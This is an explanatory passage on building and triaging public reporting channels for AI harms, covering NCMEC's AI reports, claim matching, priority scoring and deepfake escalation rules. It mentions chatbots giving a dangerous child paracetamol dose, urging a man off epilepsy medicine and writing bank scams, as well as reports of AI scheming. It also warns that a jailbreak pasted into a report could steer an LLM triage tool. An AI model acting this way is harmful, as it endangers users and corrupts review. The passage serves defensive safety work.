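NCMEC's experience with the CyberTipline shows how much confusion one vague question can cause. In October 2023 NCMEC gave companies a checkbox labelled "Generative AI" to mark files as AI-generated. Boostport's *cybertipline* (2026), a software library that follows NCMEC's reporting format, includes it as a yes/no tag for a file whose content someone believes is AI-generated. The tags for a whole report cover matters such as sextortion and spam, but not AI.

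Companies used the box to report several different things. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, lists newly generated images, text prompts asking for abuse material, attempts to upload known abuse images with a prompt, and known images found in training data. Pfefferkorn interviewed NCMEC in February 2025 and says it already knew that companies meant different things by the box.

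In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed about 380,000 of the 485,000. The headline was "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper corrected the article a day later to say that the total also included attempts to create such material. The corrected description was still wrong for most of the reports. The press release for a Senate bill later cited the article as evidence that AI-generated abuse material was spreading at an alarming rate.

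None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. A spokesperson told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the company had been checking data from outside sources before using it to train models (republished in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data*). A tool compared the files with a database of known abuse images, and Amazon had set it to accept loose matches so that it would miss as little as possible. So at least 78% of the reports in the widely quoted total did not concern AI-generated images.

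Most of the matches were also wrong. Amazon reported 1,098,047 suspected images and videos from its training data in 2025. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them as CSAM, about one in 250, and Amazon retracted the rest.

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) included all of Amazon's reports in its total of 1.5 million for the year. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now gives a total of more than 400,000 and no longer lists Amazon's reports.

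Pfefferkorn blames both Amazon and NCMEC but argues that NCMEC has to fix the form. Companies could explain themselves in a free-text box, but a company that files hundreds of thousands of automated reports may not bother. With more precise options, Amazon could have made clear from the start that it had found the files in training data. Congress and the public would then have understood the problem better, and people would not have suspected Amazon's own models of producing the images.

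NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year effort to modernise its reporting system, partly to allow more detailed reports. It added that companies control almost all of what they enter, so even an excellent form can produce poor reports. Amazon's reports had not included the files or their hashes, and NCMEC wrote to Pfefferkorn that "they choose not to give detail."

Amazon's conduct supports that reply. Boostport's library has fields for a file's original web address, its hash and whether anyone at the company has looked at it, but Amazon told Bloomberg that it did not have the data for an actionable report. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation, Presses Tech* (2026) reports that an Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company's systems were designed not to keep information about the content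 or the user. Adding fields to the form could not have recovered information that Amazon had not kept.

Pressure on Amazon achieved more. Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the company in April 2026. Amazon (2026) replied that it had since given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed material where it could find them. By August, Amazon staff were checking material from the public web before the company reported it, and its reports included the files, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). xAI had begun to include the prompts people used to make images.

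Companies other than Amazon also sent unclear reports. More than 200,000 of the roughly 400,000 reports that NCMEC now counts for 2025 do not contain enough information to show how AI was involved. Companies also leave AI-made files unmarked. Between 2023 and 2025, they marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. Software may narrow that gap. *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026) announced a Google system that identifies and tags such material.

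Both sides are right. Better options would have prevented the misleading headlines, but they would not have helped the police find anyone in Amazon's reports. NCMEC could start by using the categories in its own statistics as options on the form. These distinguish between abuse material in training data, users generating abuse images, users altering existing images, and abuse through chat. The form would also need a "don't know" option and a compulsory question about whether a person had looked at the file. NCMEC would have learned early on from that question that nobody had checked Amazon's matches.

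A channel for AI reports could easily repeat the mistake with a box marked "Medical misinformation". The mother would tick it for her chatbot's answer, and someone else would tick it for the fake video of a famous doctor. If the channel published only the total, nobody could tell whether chatbots were giving worse advice or more people were making fake videos.

### Keeping illegal images out

Most forms invite people to attach evidence. With child sexual abuse material (CSAM), that invitation could lead a well-meaning person to commit a crime. Longpre and colleagues warn that even possessing or submitting such evidence may be illegal, whether the image is real or synthetic. The organisation that runs the form would also end up storing the image and showing it to reviewers.

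The form has to ask about CSAM before it offers an upload button. The FLARE-AI paper places this question third of the three opening questions in one passage and first in another. Asking it first is safer, because people may start describing or attaching things as soon as they can.

A single question will miss some cases, because a reporter may not realise that the person in an image is a child, or may choose a category such as "harm to children" or "human rights" instead of "sexual content". Child-safety organisations wanted the warning to appear for all of these categories, and developers wanted a second check just before submission. Screening by hash will miss a newly generated image, because there is no earlier copy to match.

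FLARE-AI rejects reports involving child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Child-safety organisations suggested instead that the evidence go to a hotline and the form accept a short report without any sensitive material. The form might record only the model's name and that someone flagged a CSAM risk, with no free-text box for pasting a prompt or describing the image. This seems better because the developer still learns that its safeguards may have failed.

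The form should send people in the United States to the CyberTipline, people in the UK to the Internet Watch Foundation, and people in India to the government's National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal. INHOPE, an international network of hotlines, can help people elsewhere. If a child is in immediate danger, the form should tell the reporter to call the police. People who appear in the images can also use Take It Down, which accepts AI-generated images as well as real ones.

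The form should also tell people not to take screenshots or forward the image to the channel. They can note the app, the time and any web address, and then follow the hotline's instructions. A chatbot's own report button lets the user point to the image without making another copy, because the image is already on the developer's servers.

### The wrong dose on two forms

Suppose the medicine was paracetamol, and the chatbot told the mother to give her son a 650 mg tablet every six hours. The pharmacist said a boy of his weight should have no more than 240 mg at a time. The mother found a general AI reporting form, available only in English, and filled it in as best she could.

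| Question on the poor form | Her answer |
|---|---|
| AI system and version (compulsory) | AI chat app |
| Vulnerability, incident or hazard? (compulsory) | Incident |
| Severity from 1 to 10 (compulsory) | 10 |
| Steps to reproduce (compulsory) | I asked about fever |
| Description (compulsory) | Wrong medicine amount |
| Evidence | Screenshot of the answer |

A mother reporting a chatbot's answer chose "incident" on the form because it was the only word she recognised. Her screenshot shows the answer in Hindi but leaves out the message in which she gave her son's age. A reviewer who can't read Hindi asks the newest version of the chatbot, in English, how much paracetamol to give a four-year-old. The answer is correct, and the reviewer closes the report.

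On the good form, she taps a button under the answer and sees a few questions in Hindi.

| Question on the good form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does this involve sexual material showing a child? | No |
| Has anyone been harmed? | No, the pharmacist stopped me |
| What was wrong with the answer? | It said to give my four-year-old a 650 mg tablet |
| How do you know? | The pharmacist said no more than 240 mg for his weight |
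| What may we send to our reviewers? | The whole conversation, with my son's name hidden |
| May we use it to train our models? | No |
| May we contact you? | Yes, in the app |
| Model version, settings, app, language, region and time | The app fills these in |

The woman filing the report has typed two sentences and tapped a few options. A reviewer can now send her exact words, in Hindi, to the same version of the model as many times as needed to reproduce the error. Even a reviewer with no medical knowledge can see that a pharmacist put the limit at little more than a third of the dose the chatbot gave.

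## Sorting, matching and ranking reports

The mother's report, filled in on the good form, joins that day's queue, which may also hold complaints about the subscription price, three more reports of the same flaw and a message from somebody in danger. A triage team rejects the reports it can't deal with, matches those about known problems to earlier reports and ranks the rest. Each step saves work later but can also lose a report that mattered.

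### Rejecting what is out of scope

Many messages sent to public channels are not usable reports. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) examined 580 text messages that people sent to Indian fact-checkers between March and May 2021. The fact-checkers rated 105 of them false, 33 partly false and 58 true. The other 384, or 66%, had ratings such as "out of scope", "inconclusive" and "please send more".

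The share among all incoming tips may be quite different. The sample included only texts that fact-checkers had processed, and the researchers removed messages of fewer than five words, which would include most greetings and stray replies. They also left out images, audio and video, although more than 60% of the tips were not text.

The 66% covers several problems that need different responses. A question about the capital of India is out of scope for a fact-checker, and an automatic reply can explain that. A forwarded message about 276 newspaper distributors in Jaipur catching COVID-19 contains a claim that could be checked with a little more detail, which the fact-checkers requested. "Inconclusive" means that they could not verify the claim from credible sources. Of these, only the question about the capital should be rejected. An AI reporting channel that closes vague reports as out of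 scope will lose cases that one follow-up question could have made usable.

One message rated "out of scope" read, in translation, "Somebody please talk to me, the matter is serious". It contained no claim to check, so the rating was fair, but the sender may have been in trouble. An AI reporting channel will get messages like this too, some from people whom a chatbot has frightened or misled. Every message therefore needs a quick check for danger before the scope check.

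A strict scope rule can also exclude useful warnings. The AI Incident Database originally accepted only events that had caused harm or nearly done so. Two years after its launch, its review queue had a backlog of reports about risks that had not yet led to any such event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed a second, looser category called "issues" for these reports. A report from the researcher who asked a chatbot two hundred dosing questions would have gone there, since no child was involved. Longpre and colleagues went further with FLARE-AI, which accepts reports of every kind of flaw. This turns away fewer real problems but leaves more sorting for later.

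A menu at the start of the chat can stop some irrelevant messages. Meedan's *Insights from 5,700 fact-checks on the WhatsApp Business API* lists a reduction in unactionable content as a benefit of tipline bots, but gives no figure.

### Recognising copies

Matching means recognising that a new report concerns something already reported or answered. It is easiest when the evidence is a file identical to one in an earlier report. A computer calculates the file's hash, a short code that identifies it, and looks for that code in a list from earlier reports. If the code is there, nobody has to examine the file again.

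An ordinary hash changes completely if somebody crops a picture or saves it at lower quality. A perceptual hash is based on visual features, such as the pattern of light and dark, so a resized copy gets a hash close to the original's. The team then has to decide how close two hashes must be to count as a match. Amazon chose a loose setting when it scanned its training data, and its reviewers later confirmed only about one match in 250.

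Matching saves a lot of work if it is set up carefully. Companies sent the CyberTipline 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 48% were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 28% were unique. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over 20 years. Software recognises files that NCMEC staff have already labelled, so staff see fewer repeats and have more time for new images, which may show abuse that is still going on.

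An error in a hash list would spread to every company that uses it, so NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to their shared list. At the end of 2025, 78 companies were using that list.

Repetition also affects how NCMEC classifies a report. A "referral" contains enough information for the police to act on, usually user details, the imagery and a possible location. An "informational" report either lacks such information or concerns viral imagery that people have reported many times. NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. These add up to more than the 21.3 million reports it received, so neither figure can be treated as a share of that total.

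An AI reporting channel would do better to separate reports that lack detail from reports of known problems. Someone has to ask the reporter for more information when details are missing, but an automatic reply may be enough for a known problem.

### Recognising the same claim in other words

Hashes don't help when people retype a rumour or tell it in their own words. For that, matching systems use sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns each message into a long list of numbers, and its training pushes messages with similar meanings towards similar lists. The computer then measures how closely two lists, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

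cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each list has a length of 5, so the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25 and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. The team picks a threshold, say 0.95, and treats any pair above it as a match.

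In *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (2021), Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues built a claim-matching system for English, Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Tamil. They trained their model so that its numerical output for a Tamil sentence, for example, was nearly the same as a good English model's output for the English translation. Annotators then judged 2,343 pairs of messages and fact-checks, counting a pair as a match if one fact-check could answer both.

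The researchers scored the model with F1, which combines the share of proposed matches that are right with the share of real matches the model finds. A perfect score is 1. With a simple threshold, the model scored 0.73 across all five languages.

| Language | F1 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Hindi | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Malayalam | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 0.74 | 0.96 |
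| Tamil | 0.57 | 0.96 |

Applying the English threshold of 0.78 to every language would probably have merged many unrelated Tamil messages. With the thresholds in place, missed matches were more common than wrong ones, making up 65 of the 89 mistakes the researchers inspected. Most of the 24 wrong matches involved messages that shared some claims but not others.

More than a dozen fact-checking organisations used the model in their tiplines. Their software automatically grouped messages with a similarity above 0.95 and suggested weaker matches to staff, who could accept or reject them. This is still a sensible way to divide the work, because people spend their time on the doubtful pairs.

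Since 2021, researchers have often treated matching as a search across languages, in which a system looks for existing fact-checks that address the claim in a new post. *MultiMind at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) describes an entry in a competition on that task. Kazemi and colleagues had already seen signs that this could work. A journalist examined 137 groups of tipline messages with examples in more than one language and found the same claim across languages in 132 of them.

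Recent systems for AI incidents add another stage, in which a model judges the likely matches. *RiskNet* (2026) finds a small pool of candidate matches for each news article, predicts whether each pair concerns the same incident, and then groups the articles conservatively. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) clusters records from three incident databases and uses a language model to divide each cluster into incidents. The model is instructed to keep records apart when unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident".

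Editors at the AI Incident Database were still linking new reports to known incidents by hand in 2025. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports to test software that would give editors a ranked list of likely incidents. Including the description as well as the title improved the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points, but long descriptions did no better than short ones. It therefore makes sense for a reporting form to ask what happened, but there is little reason to require a long answer.

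### One fault, many answers

A chatbot's behaviour is harder to match than a rumour or a news story because one fault can produce thousands of different texts. Suppose a father in Kanpur asks about ibuprofen syrup for his daughter, typing Hindi in Latin letters, and the same chatbot gives him an adult dose. His conversation and the mother's differ in drug, age, unit and script, but the same fault may have caused both errors.

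Similar wording can also mislead. "Give 240 mg every six hours" and "Give 650 mg every six hours" differ by one number, but the first is safe for the mother's son and the second is dangerous. Software that compares only the text may group these two answers together and leave the father's in a group of its own. Kazemi and colleagues' data included a milder example, in which two warnings about fake pictures were almost identical except that one named Narendra Modi and the other named the cricketer Virat Kohli. Annotators marked them very dissimilar because each needs its own fact-check.

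The 2022 proposal from the AI Incident Database offers a better basis for matching. It defines a "variant" as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident. A triage team that follows this definition compares the product, the kind of error and the harm before it compares the wording of the reports.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) took a similar approach to 895 social media reports of AI systems scheming. The researchers first grouped posts with similar wording. They then merged groups if their texts were similar enough and they named the same product and the same type of action, such as deleting data, within 60 days. They also went through 14 viral incidents by hand. They accept that the method can still miss duplicates and merge separate incidents.

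The cause is the hardest part to compare, because a reviewer can't see it from the outside. The father's answer might come from the same confusion about children's doses in Hindi, or the chatbot might have misread the strength of the syrup. The developer can test this by fixing the Hindi dosing problem and running both conversations again. If the mother's answer improves and the father's doesn't, the parents found different flaws. Staff should keep every original conversation when they merge reports, so that the reports can be separated again.

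A report that matches an earlier one also shouldn't be closed until someone has checked it for new harm. If the eleventh parent to report the Hindi dosing flaw writes that a child is in hospital, the report is urgent even though the flaw is already known.

### Scoring the rest

Five criteria cover most of what a team needs to rank new reports:

- **Severity** is how badly the behaviour hurts, or could hurt, a person it reaches. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* offers a ready scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).
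- **Urgency** is how soon the harm will happen if nobody acts. It rises if the reporter has already published instructions that others could misuse.
- **Number affected** is how many people are likely to meet the same flaw, which may be far more than the number who report it.
- **Reproducibility** is how reliably a reviewer can make the behaviour happen again.
- **Actionability** is how much the recipient can do with the report as it stands.

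The scores below are illustrative, and 5 is the highest on every criterion.

| Report | Severity | Urgency | Number affected | Reproducibility | Actionability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother's report of the wrong dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 21 |
| A prompt that makes a chatbot write bank scams, with a script | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| A woman says a chatbot is urging her brother to stay off his epilepsy medicine | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 17 |
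| "Your AI said something disgusting to my daughter", with no conversation | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Adding up the scores gives a bad order. The brother could have a seizure tonight, but his sister's report comes third because it concerns one person and a reviewer may struggle to reproduce the conversation. The scam prompt ranks above it largely because the researcher wrote a better report.

A safer rule is to send any report with an urgency of 5 straight to a person instead of ranking it. The team can then rank the others by severity times number affected, which gives 16 for the dose report, 12 for the scam prompt and 3 for the report about the daughter. Reproducibility and actionability determine what to do next. The scam prompt is ready for an engineer. The team should send a question to the parent who wrote about the daughter the same day, because the severity score of 3 is a guess until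 somebody sees the conversation.

Reports marked urgent can lack the information needed to act on them. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 93% of the CyberTipline reports that the dating app Grindr marked "high priority" lacked location information. NCMEC saw Grindr's reporting improve significantly in early 2026.

Even experts disagree about severity. In a pilot for the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated ten incidents separately. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev, 2026) describes earlier research that found a similar problem in software, where about half of the duplicate bug reports in three large projects had different severity ratings.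 A one-point difference between two reports therefore means little, and a team would do better with a few broad severity bands and written examples of each.

### First come, random, priority or diversity

A team that can't handle every report needs a rule for choosing which ones to handle. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) compared four rules in a computer simulation. Each month, a simulated supervisor received an average of 25 reports from the general community, 12 from organised testing events and 5 from experts, and could do about half of the work.

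Under the first-come rule, the supervisor took reports in order of arrival. The random rule drew them by lot. The priority rule favoured those with the highest scores on this formula:

priority = ln(1 + accessibility × potential damage)

Accessibility runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. A problem with an accessibility of 0.7 and potential damage of 100 scores about 4.3. A less accessible problem, at 0.3, with potential damage of 500 scores about 5.0 and goes first. The diversity rule used the same score but gave extra weight to covering different types of risk.

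The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each rule. Dividing the average damage by the average effort of handling a report gives the potential damage each rule dealt with per unit of effort.

| Rule | Average potential damage per report handled | Average cost per report | Damage per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Priority | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
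| Diversity | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Ranking roughly doubled the result for the same effort, even though the high-priority reports took longer to handle. Adding variety reduced the result only slightly, from 50 to 47. That gap is smaller than the one between the first-come and random rules, which is probably mostly chance because neither rule considers damage.

Under both the priority and diversity rules, the supervisor handled a larger share of reports from experts and testing events, and a smaller share from the community. Cebrian and colleagues then let reporters react. If the supervisor handled fewer of a group's reports than the group expected, its members became less willing to report. Expert reporting grew while community reporting declined, and problems with user experience and content moderation came back. Handling trusted flaggers' reports first could similarly make everyone else less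 willing to report.

However, much of this result comes from the researchers' assumptions. They assumed that the typical damage in an expert's report is five times that in a community report, and that experts never report privacy problems, misinformation or bias. The simulation shows what could happen if ordinary people's reports are less serious on average, but it doesn't provide evidence that they are, and the mother's report is a good reason to doubt it.

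The researchers also tried the priority rule on 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content. It again handled the most damaging cases early, but the damage scores came from software that detects insults, threats and obscenity. A politely worded conversation about an overdose would have scored close to zero and gone to the back of the queue. The test shows that the rule puts high-scoring cases first, which is useful only if the scores measure harm.

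A sensible compromise is to spend most of the team's time on the highest-ranked reports, reserve some for each language and type of reporter, and check a small random sample of everything that ranked low or was out of scope to see what the ranking misses. Suppose staff check 200 reports from a rejected pile of 50,000 and find two serious ones. The best estimate is that the pile contains 500 serious reports. The sample is small, so the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 1,800, but even 60 would mean the filter needs work.

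### One urgent report in 400

Urgent reports are rare, which makes them hard to find even with a good filter. Suppose a channel receives 100,000 reports, of which 250 are urgent, and its filter catches 90% of the urgent ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The filter would flag 2,220 reports, of which 225, or about 10%, would be urgent.

The filter finds 225 urgent reports and misses 25. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,750, or 1,995 reports, so staff receive 2,220 alarms, of which only about one in ten is real. A reviewer who opens about nine false alarms for every real one may start to skim and miss some of the urgent reports that the filter found.

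Changing the filter moves the problem around.

| Urgent reports caught | Others wrongly flagged | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 225 | 25 | 1,995 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 225 | 25 | about 200 | 53% |
| 98% | 10% | 245 | 5 | 9,975 | 2% |

A more sensitive filter finds 20 more urgent reports, but staff have to open almost 8,000 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed report could cause. If someone could die, opening about 400 extra reports to find one more urgent case may be justified. It makes less sense if reviewers are already behind and the extra alarms delay cases they would have found anyway.

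The figure of 250 in 100,000 is realistic for at least one large hotline. In 2025, NCMEC identified and escalated more than 53,000 urgent reports among the CyberTipline's 21.3 million, or about one in 400. It found them through notifications from companies, internal alerts and manual review. The imaginary filter, with its 90% and 2% rates, would have caught about 47,700 of them, missed 5,300 and raised around 425,000 false alarms. The real proportion of urgent reports may be higher, because NCMEC could count only the ones it found.

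Nobody knows what proportion of AI reports are urgent. Staff running a new channel should measure it early by reading a random sample of reports in full, because a filter's accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of urgent and ordinary reports is of little use for predicting how many false alarms they will face.

### Language models as triage tools

Language models can read a report in many languages, fill in missing categories and suggest a priority within seconds. HackerOne already has AI agents close clear-cut reports. How well models find urgent cases depends heavily on the model and its instructions. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have tested whether models recognise patients who need help quickly.

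*CARE-Bench* (2026) measured both kinds of error in models that give triage advice to patients. GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of the urgent cases, about the same as the imaginary filter, but wrongly flagged 16.5% of the others as urgent. At that rate, a channel with 100,000 reports and 250 urgent ones would get more than 16,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 74 would be real. Gemini Pro wrongly flagged 6.0% as urgent but missed 63.7% of the cases that needed professional care of any kind. Reports about chatbots differ from patients' descriptions of their symptoms, so these rates won't apply exactly.

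Part of the difference between models comes from how readily they flag a case as urgent, which a team can adjust. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service. The service had caught only 48% of emergencies and had unnecessarily sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital. Other models, given no special instructions, caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

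The researchers asked each model separately how likely an emergency was and what the patient should do. All the models were good at telling more likely emergencies from less likely ones, but they differed in how likely an emergency had to be before they recommended going to hospital. One of the models, GPT-5-mini, is reportedly behind ChatGPT Health. When the researchers told it that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half without more false alarms.

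A triage team can set its own threshold the same way. If missing an urgent report is *R* times as bad as reviewing an ordinary one unnecessarily, the team should review any report whose chance of being urgent is above 1 / (1 + *R*). With *R* = 9 the threshold is 10%, and with *R* = 99 it is 1%. The team should write its choice of *R* into the model's instructions, or the model will apply its own. Yamin and colleagues found that these hidden values varied widely, and that some smaller models hardly changed their behaviour when told to use a different one. The team therefore has to test whether the instruction works.

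There is less direct evidence on AI incidents. The MIT pilot compared eight models with the agreed ratings of its two human reviewers. On severity, several models agreed with those ratings about as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, which was only modestly. But on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less often than chance. After the team clarified the instructions, one model, Opus 4.6, reached the human level of agreement on all five classifications. It also gave the same rating 94% of the time when the team repeated the question, compared with 69% for the cheaper Haiku 4.5. However, the pilot covered only ten incidents, and the team used the same ten to improve the instructions. Newer models have since replaced most of those it tested.

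Small models that run on a laptop are attractive because private conversations never have to leave the organisation. Kanatov and colleagues trained two of them to rate bug reports. Llama 3 8B found 36% of the critical bugs. Qwen 2.5 7B found 69%, but recognised 21% of the minor ones. Both models are old, and a newer small model may do better. A team would still need to check the new model's results on the most serious reports separately, because a model with a decent average score can still miss many emergencies.

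Using a model to rank reports for human review is safer than using it to discard them, because a valid report ranked too low stays in the queue and someone can still reach it. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) tested ranking on 119 possible software flaws that an automatic tool had been unable to confirm, 67 of which were real. To find 90% of the real flaws, analysts would need to inspect 74 reports in the order a language model suggested, compared with about 107 in random order.

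Disagreement between models can also show which reports need human review. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) examined disagreement as a signal for sending a patient's question to a human reviewer. But models can all give the same wrong answer, particularly if they were trained on similar data. Checking a random sample of the cases on which they agree would catch some of those errors.

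When a person takes over, a model can save them time by finding the important passage in a long conversation. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) concludes that models may be inconsistent in their final verdicts but are very good at picking out problematic passages, and can point reviewers to the relevant policy. For the mother's report, a useful tool would highlight her son's age in the first message and the 650 mg tablet in the chatbot's answer, and show the two side by side.

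Unlike most patients' questions, a report about AI may include a prompt that somebody wrote to manipulate a language model, and the triage tool is itself a language model. A jailbreak pasted into a report could lead the tool to mark the report as harmless, or to give a spammer's complaint top priority. The tool should therefore not be able to delete reports or contact anyone, and staff should test it with hostile reports before they rely on its rankings.

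## When to pass a report to an expert

In the mother's case, a pharmacist had already assessed the dose. If the mother had written only "I think this dose is too high", a general reviewer would have had to choose between her opinion, the chatbot's answer and web search results. An escalation rule sets in advance who answers such questions, so a tired reviewer doesn't have to decide on the spot.

### What the rule has to state

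A usable rule states what triggers it, which specialist to contact, what evidence to send, when the answer is due, and who decides if experts disagree. A rule for dosing errors might read: "If a report mentions a medicine, a dose and a child, send the whole conversation to the on-call pharmacist, who answers within four hours. If the pharmacist is unsure or a second pharmacist disagrees, the duty doctor decides."

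The rule for passing a report to an expert has to rely on things a reviewer can recognise without the expert's knowledge. For example, reviewers could send a pharmacist any answer that mentions a medicine, a dose and a child, since anyone who reads the language can spot those. The pharmacist would then also see some perfectly good answers. "Escalate medically dangerous answers" would not work as a rule, because a reviewer who could recognise a dangerous answer would hardly need the pharmacist.

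The reviewer should send the expert a specific question along with the evidence. "Is this dose safe for a four-year-old?" gets a quicker and more useful answer than "Please review". If the expert misses the deadline, there should be a set next step, such as an automatic call to a second pharmacist, so that the report doesn't sit unanswered.

When experts disagree, the right response depends on which mistake is worse. If two forensic experts can't agree whether a video is fake, the channel can say that the result is inconclusive. If two biologists disagree about whether a chatbot's answer would help somebody make a toxin, it is safer to treat the answer as dangerous until a third has reviewed it. Neither default works for calling the police, so a named person has to make that decision, because a needless call and a missed one can both do serious harm.

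### Skill and authority

Some reports need an expert, such as a forensic analyst, doctor, biologist or child-protection specialist. Others need someone who can act on them, such as the police, an ambulance service or the senior manager who can withdraw a model. Teams get into trouble when they treat these as a single escalation path, with experts as the first step and authorities as the next.

One woman wrote that a chatbot was urging her brother to stay off his epilepsy medicine. A neurologist could judge how bad the advice was, but the brother might have a seizure before the neurologist replied. The reviewer should immediately tell her to contact her brother's doctor, or emergency services if he is in danger, and send the conversation to the neurologist at the same time.

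Sometimes one organisation can both identify an AI-generated clip and act against the person who made it. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, offers a tool that recognises clips made with its own software, and the company can ban the customers who made them. It banned a series of users after India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit passed cases to it. However, the tool can't recognise voices made with other companies' software, so a negative result doesn't show that a recording is real.

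### Three tools out of how many?

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit opened its WhatsApp tipline in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in India's national election. An alliance of fact-checkers set it up with support from Meta, which owns WhatsApp. Meta's *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) announced a chatbot in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. The unit's head, Pamposh Raina, described the unit's procedure in *Year of elections*.

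Suppose a family forwards the video in which a famous doctor recommends an adult dose of paracetamol for children. A staff member reviews it. If anything about it suggests AI, staff run it through several detection tools. If at least three indicate AI manipulation, the unit sends the video to outside forensic experts. Once it has their analysis, the unit writes a report, publishes it on its website and sends it to the family.

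The three-tool rule saves experts from looking at every suspicious file, but how much it saves depends on how many tools the staff run. Suppose each tool catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine files, and the tools make their mistakes independently. These rates are illustrative. Out of 1,000 files, 300 of them fake, the experts would receive the following:

| Rule | Fakes sent to experts | Fakes missed | Genuine files sent |
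|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 tools | 299 | 1 | 287 |
| 3 of 3 tools | 103 | 197 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 tools | 251 | 49 | 6 |
| 3 of 10 tools | 300 | 0 | 49 |

Sending experts only what at least three of five tools flag cuts their work by more than half compared with sending anything that one tool flags, but it misses 48 more fakes. With only three tools, the same threshold misses most of the fakes. The rule should therefore specify how many tools to run as well as how many must flag an item, particularly if staff would otherwise use whichever tools are free or working that day.

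Ten tools look almost perfect in the table only because the calculation assumes that they make mistakes independently, but detection tools often share weaknesses. Raina notes that they have trouble with AI-generated speech, especially over background noise or music. If each of five tools catches only 30% of fakes with noisy audio, the three-tool rule sends 16% of them to the experts. During the election, the unit saw more videos with a synthetic audio track than full deepfakes, so the rule is probably weakest on the kind of fake that people were sending most.

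Using more detection tools doesn't help if they all look for the same thing. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) points out that many detectors analyse faces, so they are ineffective on footage of explosions, fires or night operations. Five such tools could all fail to flag a fake video of an air strike, and a reviewer might mistake their agreement for confirmation that the video is real.

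The unit's staff are another filter, because they run the tools only on files that somebody suspects. That was more reassuring in 2024 than it is now. Wojciak and anlen say that one of the most convincing AI news videos their project had seen showed a fake anchor discussing Ecuador's referendum, with steady lighting and believable gestures.

A second trigger would cover many of these gaps. Whatever the tools indicate, staff should be able to send a file to an expert if the tools handle that kind of file badly, if it could do serious harm within hours, or if an experienced reviewer still thinks something is wrong with it. The unit could limit the extra work by capping how many files each reviewer may send this way.

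The family with the doctor's video also needs to know whether the medical advice is correct, which no forensic expert can tell them. The unit establishes whether a recording is authentic and leaves fact-checking to its partners, which were 12 media organisations when Raina wrote. If the video was genuine but the doctor had misspoken, a reply of only "authentic" could persuade the family to give the dose. The unit includes its partners' fact-checks in its replies, which reduces this danger. For medical advice, an AI reporting channel should wait for both the forensic result and the fact-check, or warn the family that one is missing.

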